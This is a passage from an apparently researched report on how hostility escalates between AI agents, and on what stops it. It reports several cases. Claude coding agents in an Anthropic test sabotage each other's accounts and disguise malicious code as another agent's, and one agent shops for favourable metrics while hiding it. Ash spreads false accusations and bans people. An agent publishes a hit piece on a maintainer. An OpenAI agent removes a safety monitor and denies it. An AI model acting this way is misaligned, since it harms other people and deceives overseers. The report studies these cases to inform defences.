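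Preference training changes the model itself. The researchers paired the replies an agent wrote at the same point in the constructive and hostile versions of a conversation, then trained the model to prefer the calmer reply even when it was reading the hostile version. About 4,000 such pairs taught it to answer as it would have if nobody had been abusive.

| Defence | Average effect | 95th percentile | Sub-threshold gap |
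|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.905 | 0.015 |
| Output filter | 0.061 | 0.651 | 0.014 |
| Preference training | 0.061 | 0.780 | 0.009 |
| Cleaning the transcript | 0.031 | 0.175 | 0.005 |
| Cleaning the memory | 0.081 | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| Cleaning both | 0.011 | 0.137 | 0.001 |
| Cleaning both, with preference training | 0.006 | 0.103 | 0.001 |

Cleaning the transcript was the most effective single measure, and the only one that removed most of the severe replies. Preference training halved the average effect but left the worst replies almost as bad as before. When the researchers combined it with either kind of cleaning, it roughly halved the remaining effect, so it seems to address a separate part of the problem, the model's tendency to match the tone of what it reads.

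The output filter did surprisingly badly. Wang and colleagues describe it as removing abusive messages before they reach the transcript or the summary, so it should work much like cleaning the transcript. The main difference is that the filter leaves a placeholder, while cleaning leaves a civil version of the message. It is not obvious why this difference would double the average effect.

The gap on Llama was small from the start. Its standard error was 0.008, so a value of 0.015 is barely distinguishable from zero, and the differences in the last column are weak evidence about which defence stops laundering. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to Llama's stronger tendency to refuse in hostile contexts.

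GPT-4o mini is the better test of when to clean because its gap was large. Rewriting finished summaries left the gap at 0.086. Cleaning each message before the model summarised it cut the gap to less than 0.001, whether the software deleted the abusive messages or rewrote them.

Cleaning the conversation before the model summarises it lets a classifier find insults while they are still in plain words. If the software removes them at that point, the summariser has a calmer conversation to describe. A filter on finished summaries misses a laundered summary because the insult is already gone and the summary scores below the filter's threshold.

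The argument is sound, but the experiment supports it less firmly than it appears to. None of GPT-4o mini's unfiltered summaries scored above 0.5, so a filter that rewrites summaries above 0.5 should have changed nothing. Yet with the filter on, the average effect fell from 0.168 to 0.024, so the runs must have differed in some other way. Another defence skipped the summary update whenever a message scored above 0.5. According to the researchers' formula, this keeps abusive messages away from the summariser entirely, yet a gap of 0.103 remained. The cleaning that worked also changed the stored messages, which later agents may have read directly. This could explain its success just as well as the order of the steps does.

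Cleaning messages before storing them is still the better choice for someone building an agent. It did best in both sets of tests, and it covers both the transcript and the summary. But any such filter depends on its classifier, and a polite message that accuses a supplier of fraud would probably pass at every stage.

### Other evidence on what agents carry forward

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. Wang and colleagues used two small models from 2024, which differed considerably from each other. The conversations were short and about politics, and a single classifier produced all the scores. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gives a general reason for caution, since it rated none of its findings about groups of agents as transferable after 9,115 runs with twelve models.

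Tone may also matter less when agents have something to win. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents play Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly on the other side. They rewrote one player's messages to be blunter or more polite while trying to keep the content the same, then replayed that day of the game from a saved point. The other players' trust in the speaker did not change, and neither did their votes or night-time moves after correction for the number of tests. But bluntness is much milder than abuse, and each replay covered only one day, so the experiment could not detect a grudge that lasted into the next. The agents were also blunt in ordinary play, where they made 88% of potentially offensive remarks, such as accusations, without any softening.

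On Moltbook, negative posts had a moderate effect on the next reply. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) classified almost 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. About 30% of replies to negative messages were negative, compared with 17% of replies to neutral ones. Most replies to negative messages were neutral. The share of negative replies stayed about the same as threads got deeper, at 19.6% of first replies and 19.9% of later ones. Negative sentiment is much broader than hostility, since it includes an agent complaining about a software bug.

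Ben Chaabane and colleagues found little evidence that negativity carries over from one day to the next. They tested whether the mood of one day's posts predicted the next day's comments better than that day's comments, and it did not. But the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.54 and 0.55. A mood that persisted for several days would produce the same result, and so would a gloomy topic that stayed popular, so the test can't determine whether negativity carries over.

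The best evidence that long memories can prolong a conflict comes from games without insults. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds. In each game an agent could cooperate or try to gain at the others' expense, and the researchers varied how many past rounds it could see. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In one of the steepest falls, GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80. It was playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it.

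The researchers then tested whether the length of the history or its content was responsible. In one game they kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so content mattered more than length. This supports the idea behind cleaning a transcript, although the trigger here was conflicting goals rather than hostile wording. Falsifying the record is also drastic, because an agent that believes its partner has always been fair is easy to exploit.

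When the history was longer, the agents used fewer words about trust and sustained cooperation in their written reasoning (57% fewer for GPT-OSS-20B), but suspicious words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) reports a related pattern in Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose reasoning about its memories turned from positive to negative as its memory got longer.

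Reasoning before acting often made matters worse. In the most extreme case in *The Memory Curse*, Llama 3.3 70B could see the same 80 rounds in both conditions, but it cooperated in every round when it answered directly and in 7% of rounds when it first wrote out its reasoning. The researchers suggest that agents use the extra space to list past betrayals, which makes retaliation easier to justify. Private reasoning may give an agent a chance to stop and think when it has little to hold against its partner, but a long record of grievances gives it more to build a case from.

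Memory can also lead to bad actions without a quarrel. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), office assistants and tool-using agents broke rules more often as their memories filled up, even though nobody was attacking them. The design choices most closely linked to the rule-breaking were how widely an agent searched its memory and how heavily it summarised. The agents in the toxicity experiments, by contrast, had no tools, so they could not cancel an order or delete a file however hostile their replies became.

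## From hostile words to harmful actions

Suppose the café gives its buying agent a company card and shares an online ordering system with the shop. A quarrel over a coffee grinder could then lead to more than a lost sale. Either agent could cancel the other's orders, dispute a payment or lock the other out of the system.

To take a harmful action, an agent needs the means, such as a tool or a permission. It also needs a reason, because cancelling someone's order, for example, seldom helps with a task unless the order's owner is in the way. And it has to treat the other agent as an opponent rather than a colleague with different instructions. An insult provides no means and rarely a reason, so if it leads to harmful action at all, it probably does so by making the other agent look like an opponent.

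Models can reach that conclusion without any insult. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows one model through a repeated game against a tit-for-tat player, which copies the other side's last move. In round 17, the model considered, correctly, that its opponent might be reciprocating. But within the first 6% of its written reasoning, it became preoccupied with the idea that the opponent was trying to punish and exploit it, and it eventually defected. This is one round chosen as a case study, so it can't show how often models make this mistake.

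When one agent makes a hostile move, the other tends to retaliate. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), two agents cooperated for several rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma until one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy". Each agent's next move depended mostly on the other's latest hostile move, so a pair that could not talk could get stuck in mutual defection. If they could exchange messages, a well-meaning agent could get the pair out of it by announcing its next move.

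### Three coding agents and one backend

In a test Anthropic ran in August 2026, three coding agents had both the means and a reason to fight. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model worked from separate virtual machines on a fourth, which held a Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server). Anthropic told each copy to migrate the backend to a different language from the one it gave the others. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 per model. It based the test on behaviour it had already seen in real use.

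Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents used increasingly aggressive methods to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down rival programs and disguised malicious code as another agent's.

The three copies were right that other agents were getting in the way, but those agents were doing so only because somebody had told them to do an incompatible job. All three copies may have made the same mistake because copies of one model tend to act alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of code. If one copy mistakes a failed update for sabotage, the other two probably will too, and their belief becomes true once they respond with real sabotage.

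The agents didn't need anything like anger to reach this point. In its private reasoning, Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access and called the idea "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the live system unusable. A polite agent could weigh these harms just as easily as a rude one.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

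- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up and refused to take part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a resolution.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going when time ran out.

Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved for each model. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 did best by far, reaching truces in about 118 of 120 runs (98%).

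That figure describes only how the conflicts ended, and agents can do damage before a truce. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then undid its actions and made peace. Anthropic found that these more capable models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict, because they could take forceful action faster. If this took down a live system, the outage could harm its owner even if the agents later apologised.

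Some agents apologised. In many of the successful episodes, agents cleaned up their code and left notes that admitted to malicious behaviour, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which language ran the application best. The agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents conceded and abandoned their users' requests.

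Anthropic built the conflict into the agents' instructions, and the interference followed as soon as they began to work, so rudeness did not start it. The truces suggest that how the agents interpreted the interference also mattered. Their instructions remained incompatible after a truce, but they had come to attribute one another's actions to conflicting orders rather than hostility. However, the models that worked this out may also have been more restrained in other ways. A cleaner test would be to tell half of the groups at the start what everyone's instructions were. Leaving an insulting note in the code in some episodes and a civil one in others would show whether wording has any additional effect.

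Agents can interfere severely with each other even when none of them intends harm. Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they sent it automated requests up to 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. An agent that could see only its own rejected jobs would have had trouble telling this congestion from an attack.

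### Accusations in *Agents of Chaos*

An agent can also learn from someone else that it has enemies, rather than working it out for itself as Anthropic's agents did. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave a group of agents their own email accounts, long-term memory, a shared chat server and wide control over their machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The resulting sixteen case studies show what can happen but not how often, and the agents were deliberately set up against the software's security advice.

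The most relevant case took place shortly after the two weeks ended. A researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash and reported an emergency, saying that someone named Haman Harasha was threatening to harm the owner and all Jews. Haman is the villain in the biblical Book of Esther, so the name might have made a careful reader suspicious. The researcher told Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its entire contact list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but a temporary suspension there stopped it. Within minutes, recipients were asking what was going on.

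Ash was following what looked like its owner's orders, so this was not retaliation. But it shows that an agent with a contact list can make an unchecked accusation public within minutes. If the accusation had been about another agent, every agent that read it could have been suspicious of the accused agent the next time they talked.

Agents can also pass on such judgments without being told to. When two agents, Doug and Mira, posted summaries of their recent work, Doug noticed that the same researcher had asked both to move files. Doug warned Mira that this was an attempt to trick them, and Mira, which had complied, agreed to refuse in future. Doug was right, but Mira changed its mind because of another agent's opinion, and a mistaken opinion could have persuaded it in the same way. The change may not have lasted, since Shapira and colleagues found no record of it in Mira's memory files.

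An accusation can lead directly to action if an agent has the authority to punish. Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" for the chat server, stored in a document that the researcher could still edit, and later added a list of banned members accused of invented offences such as violence. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed the people on the list. Ash also followed an instruction in the document to try to get other agents to shut down, and sent one of them manipulative emails. Nobody had insulted Ash, and the agents it targeted had done nothing to it.

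Some agents make accusations for their own benefit. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, agents could report one another for breaking rules, and some asked others to report a third agent. In a simulated fishery, some used the threat of a report as leverage over competitors.

Only one of the sixteen cases in *Agents of Chaos* began with someone angrily confronting an agent, and that person was a human. The agent, Ash, had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them told it that he was extremely upset. He rejected every remedy it offered and accused it of lying. Ash deleted the researchers' names from its memory, showed him the changes and agreed to leave the server. It also intended to stop helping other users, and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but then replied to the next person. Ash would not show him its whole memory file,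 though, and eventually refused to erase it.

Here hostile words led to harmful action, but Ash harmed itself and its owner rather than the person attacking it. This fits the appeasement seen in Claude's emotion vectors and GPT-5.4's price negotiations, although Ash ran on a different company's model. The complaint was also justified, which probably made it harder to resist. Ash changed course at once when its owner told it to stay and to kick out anyone who wanted it gone.

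No case began with one agent being hostile to another. The closest was a false accusation by an agent outside the experiment. Ash had wiped its own email set-up to protect a researcher's secret and then boasted about it on Moltbook. The other agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, but the researcher had given Ash the secret and asked it to delete the email. The case study records no reply from Ash.

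### Simulated international crises

Researchers have studied escalation between agents longest in simulated wars, where the game gives agents ways to do harm. Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early study in 2024. As *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, eight agents played eight nations for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now long out of date.

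In the most detailed recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention, and the options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18% of the actual uses of nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession in any of the 21 games, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.4, by contrast, made concessions to an abusive seller, which suggests that what a model does under pressure depends heavily on the role it is playing.

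However, Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that backed down after a nuclear strike would therefore usually lose territory. Each leader's briefing also described the other side as dangerous, one as an ideologically driven adversary and the other as an imperialist power determined to keep its dominance. The models therefore had reasons to fight each other before either had sent a message.

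GPT-5.2's behavior changed greatly with the situation. In games without a deadline, its median peak escalation was 175 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, and it lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, the median was 900 and it won 75%. The deadlines came with different crisis scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change, but rudeness is not a plausible explanation.

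Payne's games also included accidents, in which the software replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. The opponent saw the action but could not tell that it was unintended, so the accidents are a military version of interference that looks hostile. Accidents happened in 86% of games. They turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into all-out nuclear war, which only Gemini chose deliberately.

The models' statements were a poor guide to their actions. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, its actions were more aggressive than announced 70% of the time. Threats can be just as misleading when they overstate what an agent can do. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between models, 28% of the messages that losing players sent in the last few turns contained a threat or a boast. One losing player told the winner to "surrender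 or be crushed". An agent that believed such a message might launch a pre-emptive attack on a player that could no longer hurt it.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise a state in 76 crises. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. The rate rose for three of the eight when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option. Those sentences changed the stakes and drew attention to the nuclear option, so they do not test the effect of tone. The models also made each decision in isolation, with no opponent to respond. When asked the same question five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

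*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) came closer to testing provocation. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other parties in a dispute over who controls Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In English-language games, prompts that emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its usual level. But the models may not have been reacting to hostility, because a threat of coercion gives a country a practical reason to resist even when the threat is polite.

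Escalation over time is weak evidence of provocation for a similar reason. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), every model chose more severe actions in the second round of a geopolitical simulation than in the first, as did the human participants. The scenario had changed between rounds, and a worsening crisis can call for a stronger response even if nobody has been provoked.

### Separating messages from incentives

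*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) kept the incentives fixed and varied whether agents could talk. In each period, two agents chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was attacking alone, then mutual peace, then mutual attack, and the worst was being attacked while doing nothing. Each of the four models played 20 games in each version.

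Without messages, 65% of games ended in war, compared with 42.5% when agents had a public message channel. Adding a third agent raised the figure to 81.3%, and telling the agents that the game would last exactly ten periods raised it to 100%.

A short calculation shows why an agent's expectations matter so much in this game. Chupilkin only ranked the outcomes, but suppose that they are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and that continued peace after this period is worth another F points. If an agent thinks that the other will attack now with probability p, then

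value of attacking = 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p

value of doing nothing = (1 − p)(2 + F)

Doing nothing is better as long as

p < 1 − 1/F

If F is 4, an agent should hold back unless it thinks an attack is more than 75% likely. In the last period F is zero, so attacking is always better, and agents that know when the game ends can reason backwards from there. Adding a third agent makes an attack more likely. If two opponents each have an independent 50% chance of attacking, there is a 75% chance that at least one will.

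The calculation also suggests how an insult could lead to an attack when there is nothing new to gain. An insult that raised the agent's estimate of p from 70% to 80% would make it strike first, while one that raised the estimate from 20% to 40% would not change its decision. On this account, hostile wording matters most between agents that already half expect an attack, and hardly at all between agents with good reason to trust each other.

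Chupilkin's results don't show that anything the agents said prevented war. Without messages, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, and with messages, 33 of 34 did. According to the design description, agents could read each other's messages only from the next period onwards. If so, the entire drop in first-period wars, from 51 to 33, must have come from something other than the messages, such as knowing that talking was possible. GPT-5, for example, could plan for a future in which each side would announce attacks a turn in advance.

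The results also varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet never went to war in either version, so it could not contribute to the difference. GPT-5 Mini had the largest reduction, at 45 percentage points. GPT-5 used the channel partly for aggression, and almost half of its public messages argued openly for dominance or striking first.

None of these experiments measures what hostile wording does by itself. Chupilkin varied whether agents could send messages, but the agents decided what to write. Payne's models also wrote their own statements. Jensen and colleagues, like Adl and Williams, changed the situation described in the prompt. A small change to Chupilkin's game would provide the missing test. Before the first move, each agent would receive a message promising not to attack first. In half of the games, the message would also contain an insult. The promise and the payoffs would be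 the same in both halves, so any difference in the number of wars would be due to the insult.

### The matplotlib dispute

The best-documented case outside the laboratory of an agent retaliating after a rejection had a human target. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun responded to an issue labelled as a good first task by offering a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In *WTF*, a report for the German technology site Heise, Mossdorf also attributes the attack to the rejection of the code.

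*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account on The Shamblog, describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code, so it was more than an angry reply. The agent had a blog where it could publish an attack, a rejected change it was trying to get accepted, and a story in which the maintainer was unfairly blocking it.

Matplotlib keeps some simple tasks for newcomers, and an agent that takes one deprives a beginner of the chance to do it. The rejection reflected this conflict of goals, but the agent treated an ordinary decision as mistreatment. Shambaugh responded patiently, writing that people and agents were still working out how to deal with each other, and that he would extend the agent grace and hoped it would do the same.

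It is less clear how far the agent acted on its own. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a summary of a later post by Shambaugh, reports that the operator, unknown at first, came forward anonymously and described supervising the agent very little, running it with scheduled jobs and models from several providers. If that is accurate, no person ordered the attack. But the operator has an obvious motive to play down their part, and a general instruction to stand up for its work could have pushed the agent towards a post like this.

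The harm also spread beyond the agent's own post. The Shamblog reports that an Ars Technica article about the dispute contained quotes that an AI tool had made up. Another agent reading about the case could have picked up both the original accusation and the invented quotes, with no easy way to tell that either was unreliable.

If a reviewing agent had been in Shambaugh's position, it might have answered the post with one of its own, or used its permissions to block the other agent from the project. We can't tell from this dispute what an agent would have done, because Shambaugh is a person and chose not to escalate. Conflicts between deployed agents do occur. Anthropic modelled its coding test on one it had seen in real use, but it has not published an account of that incident, so we can't check whether a hostile message played any part.

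## What can stop an escalating exchange, and at what cost

People who build and run agents can interrupt a quarrel through the rules they write, the agents' training, or the software that carries messages, or they can step in themselves. Almost every measure also hinders something useful, such as a justified complaint or a quick deal.

### Published rules on treating other agents

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, makes courtesy between agents conditional. Claude should be courteous to agents it isn't working for "if they maintain basic courtesy also", and it can be suspicious of those that are clearly adversarial. Anthropic wants Claude to adapt its treatment of other agents to the context while keeping the values and judgment that guide its dealings with people. The document doesn't instruct Claude to answer rudeness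 with rudeness.

The condition would apply to a rival in a negotiation but not to a managing agent, which counts as a user or operator for the agents it directs. Under the constitution, Claude should also treat any commands in a rival's message as information rather than as orders it must obey. If the shop's agent told the café's agent to shut up and cancel its other orders, the café's agent should note the demand but would not have to comply.

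OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, similarly gave no authority by default to quoted text or text from tools. This protection depends on how a developer builds the software, because messages labelled as coming from the user carry authority, and developers may also use that label for other data. A developer who passes on a rival's messages unquoted under that label risks letting the rival give the agent orders.

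OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. An insult from another agent may well be such a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the main changes, and none is a rule about hostile agents. The closest is a new default to follow relevant social norms, which leaves many cases unsettled, since hard bargaining is normal in some markets and offensive in others.

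Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version drops "kindness" and a section on loving humanity. He thinks this was a mistake, because OpenAI treated both as style guidance and he doesn't consider them matters of style. He also notes a new rule against delegating to get around a prohibition. Under that rule, an agent that may not lock out a rival shouldn't ask another agent to do it.

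Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

### Does conditional courtesy deter abuse?

Game theorists have studied a version of this question for decades using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual scoring, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It deters exploitation because it answers every defection by defecting in the next round.

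Tit-for-tat is vulnerable to misunderstanding. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one misreads a friendly move as a defection. It retaliates, the other player retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another error happens to break the pattern.

Occasional forgiveness ends the feud. If each player ignores a defection with probability g, a single misread move leads on average to

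(1 − g) / g

further retaliations after the first. Forgiveness also makes a player easier to exploit. Against it, an opponent that always defects earns 5 points when forgiven and 1 when not, or 1 + 4g per round on average.

| Chance of forgiving (g) | Further retaliations after the first | Average score of a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No end | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.4 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.3 |
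| 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 |

Constant defection beats mutual cooperation only if g is above one half. But a single defection comes out ahead if g is above one third, because it gains 2 points at once and loses an average of 3(1 − g) in the next round. Nowak and Sigmund reached the same figure in *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992) by simulating populations in which successful strategies spread. Strict tit-for-tat helped cooperation get started, but a generous version that forgave about one defection in three then replaced it.

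This is a good argument for letting some insults pass, particularly for agents that often misread each other. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of mistaking any firm message for a rude one. Over 40 messages, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. If two copies of Claude are each courteous only when the other is, one mistake could lead first one and then the other to stop being courteous.

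The game gives weaker support for answering rudeness with rudeness, because retaliation works there by taking points from the offender, while a rude reply costs a selling agent no money. Withdrawing courtesy could therefore provoke the seller without deterring it. Refusing to make concessions does cost the seller money. A buyer that answers "only an idiot would offer $350" by calmly repeating its offer gives the seller no reward for the insult and nothing hostile to respond to. Developers would do better to make an agent's concessions, but not its courtesy, depend on how the other agent behaves.

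Deterrence also requires the offender to face consequences later. Anthropic points out that agents trading in a market don't yet have reputations to protect, courts that could hear a complaint, or colleagues who will remember how they behaved. A seller that will never meet the same buyer again, or that will forget the encounter, has little reason to behave well.

Developers are in a different position, because their models repeatedly meet the same kinds of counterpart. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in many others. They are writing about honesty, but the same applies to giving in to abuse. If one copy of a model gives an abusive counterpart a discount, the other copies probably will too.

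### Training an agent to be firm and civil

Training can lower an agent's gain more directly than a written rule can, although the preference training that Wang and colleagues tested did little about the worst replies. But the agent may also become easier to exploit, as Opus 4.8 did when it lost money to scams.

Training an agent to be generally more trusting or more suspicious won't stop an escalating exchange. Anthropic tested Claude models with four scripted informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The models used the informants' reports to choose routes and make similar decisions, and the reports overlapped enough to expose the liar. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its routing decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models, which more suspicion would have helped, fell to 62%.

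In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, and only facts held by individual agents showed that it was wrong. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. To choose correctly, the groups needed agents to speak up and to take a lone dissenter seriously. Many teams of agents already disagree too little, and training them to avoid conflict could make them disagree even less.

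Anderson suggests that toughness may also make an agent less willing to accept correction, because pressure to resist exploitation may tie it more closely to its current goal. An agent that ignores a bully might also ignore its owner's instruction to stop.

Askell and Carlsmith warn that training Claude in even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. A model trained never to answer back might learn that it is the sort of agent that gives in. A safer set of training examples would include agents politely refusing abusive demands and accepting correct criticism even when it comes with an insult.

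### Leaving the conversation

An agent that leaves an exchange can't be provoked any further. In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end chats (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*). It added the feature mainly out of concern for its models' possible welfare, and intended it for extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. Anthropic told Claude to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation had failed, or when the user asked it to. Claude was not to do so if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

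The person could start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The feature applied only to Anthropic's consumer chat apps, so it did not cover two agents exchanging messages through other software. A developer who wants an agent to be able to leave such an exchange has to build that in, for example by adding a "quit" move like the one in the price negotiations run by Liu and colleagues.

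When an agent decides to end an exchange, the software has to enforce that decision. Ash, the agent in *Agents of Chaos*, announced that it was done but kept replying. It could not have done so if the software had closed the channel.

An agent that leaves gives up whatever the conversation might still have produced. If the café's agent did as well in the grinder sale as GPT-5.4 did in those price negotiations, staying with the abusive seller would be worth about $9 to the café, and finding an ordinary one would be worth about $28. If looking elsewhere costs nothing, leaving is the better choice as long as the chance of finding an ordinary seller with the same grinder is above 9/28, or roughly one in three. An agent buying a common product should therefore leave early. A coding agent that shares a project with its abuser may have no one else to work with, and leaving might stop its work altogether.

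### Turn limits, pauses and forms

A turn limit caps how long hostility can build up. In the earlier example where hostility grew by a fifth each round, a limit of three messages each would have stopped the selling agent's hostility at 0.58, well short of the maximum. But a limit doesn't prevent early harm, and nearly all the wars in Chupilkin's game began in the first period.

Limits also cut off ordinary debates. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, debates without a toxic agent took about eight or nine arguments on average, so a limit of six would have ended many of them before the agents agreed. An announced limit may even cause the harm it is meant to prevent, as seems to have happened in Chupilkin's games with a known end. It is probably better to hide the exact limit, or to hand the conversation to a person when the agents reach it.

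Pauses have worked well in financial markets. During the 2010 flash crash, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in a major stock-index futures contract for five seconds. The US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reported that prices stabilised when trading resumed and began to recover soon afterwards.

A pause would do less for two language models than for two people. People may calm down if they wait, but a model that reads the same context an hour later is as likely to write an angry reply as it was before. For a pause to help, something has to change in the meantime. A person might read the exchange, or software might clean the text before it reaches the agent's memory. Pausing can also do harm, since an offer can expire during the delay, and a rival that learns what triggers a pause could send insults just to stall.

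Structured messages leave agents no room for hostile wording. The café's agent and the shop's agent could fill in a form with a price, a delivery date and a reason chosen from a list, so that "Only an idiot would open at $350" becomes an offer of $480 with the reason "bid too low". But this does nothing about conflicting goals or interference. The two pricing programs on Amazon escalated even though they exchanged only prices.

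A form also prevents agents from explaining themselves or apologizing. The truces between Anthropic's coding agents depended on both, because the agents had to learn that their orders conflicted. One compromise is to use forms for routine bargaining and allow free text, with abuse removed, when an agent reports a problem.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on common practices, which might prevent some interference. But selling agents can use the same kind of channel to collude, which may be worse for shoppers than conflict between sellers. The company put three to eight selling agents in a pricing game and gave them a private way to talk, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the company removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded by matching one another's prices on a public listings board.

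### Putting a person or an agent in charge

A person can change incompatible instructions or tell both agents to stop, which neither agent can do, but reviewing messages takes time. If 1,000 of an agent's 100,000 messages are hostile, as in the earlier example, and a person spends two minutes on each, the review takes more than 33 hours. Software could instead refer only the cases where an agent was also about to cancel an order, make a payment or revoke access. If those were one in twenty, the review would take less than two hours. The person would not see mild rudeness, but would see the exchanges most likely to do damage.

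Somebody has to notice an escalating exchange before it can be stopped, and agents are unreliable at this. The managing agents in the tests by Cassel and colleagues rarely complained about an abusive reviewer. Mowshowitz reports that under the new Model Spec, GPT should support human oversight and flag evidence that someone or something has compromised it. But Constantin reports that a week before the Spec's release, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The software that refers a dispute to a person should therefore run where the agents involved can't change it.

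If no person is available, a developer might put another agent in charge. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how to do this, although it covers neglected problems, not hostility. Its agents were all Claude models cooperating towards a shared goal.

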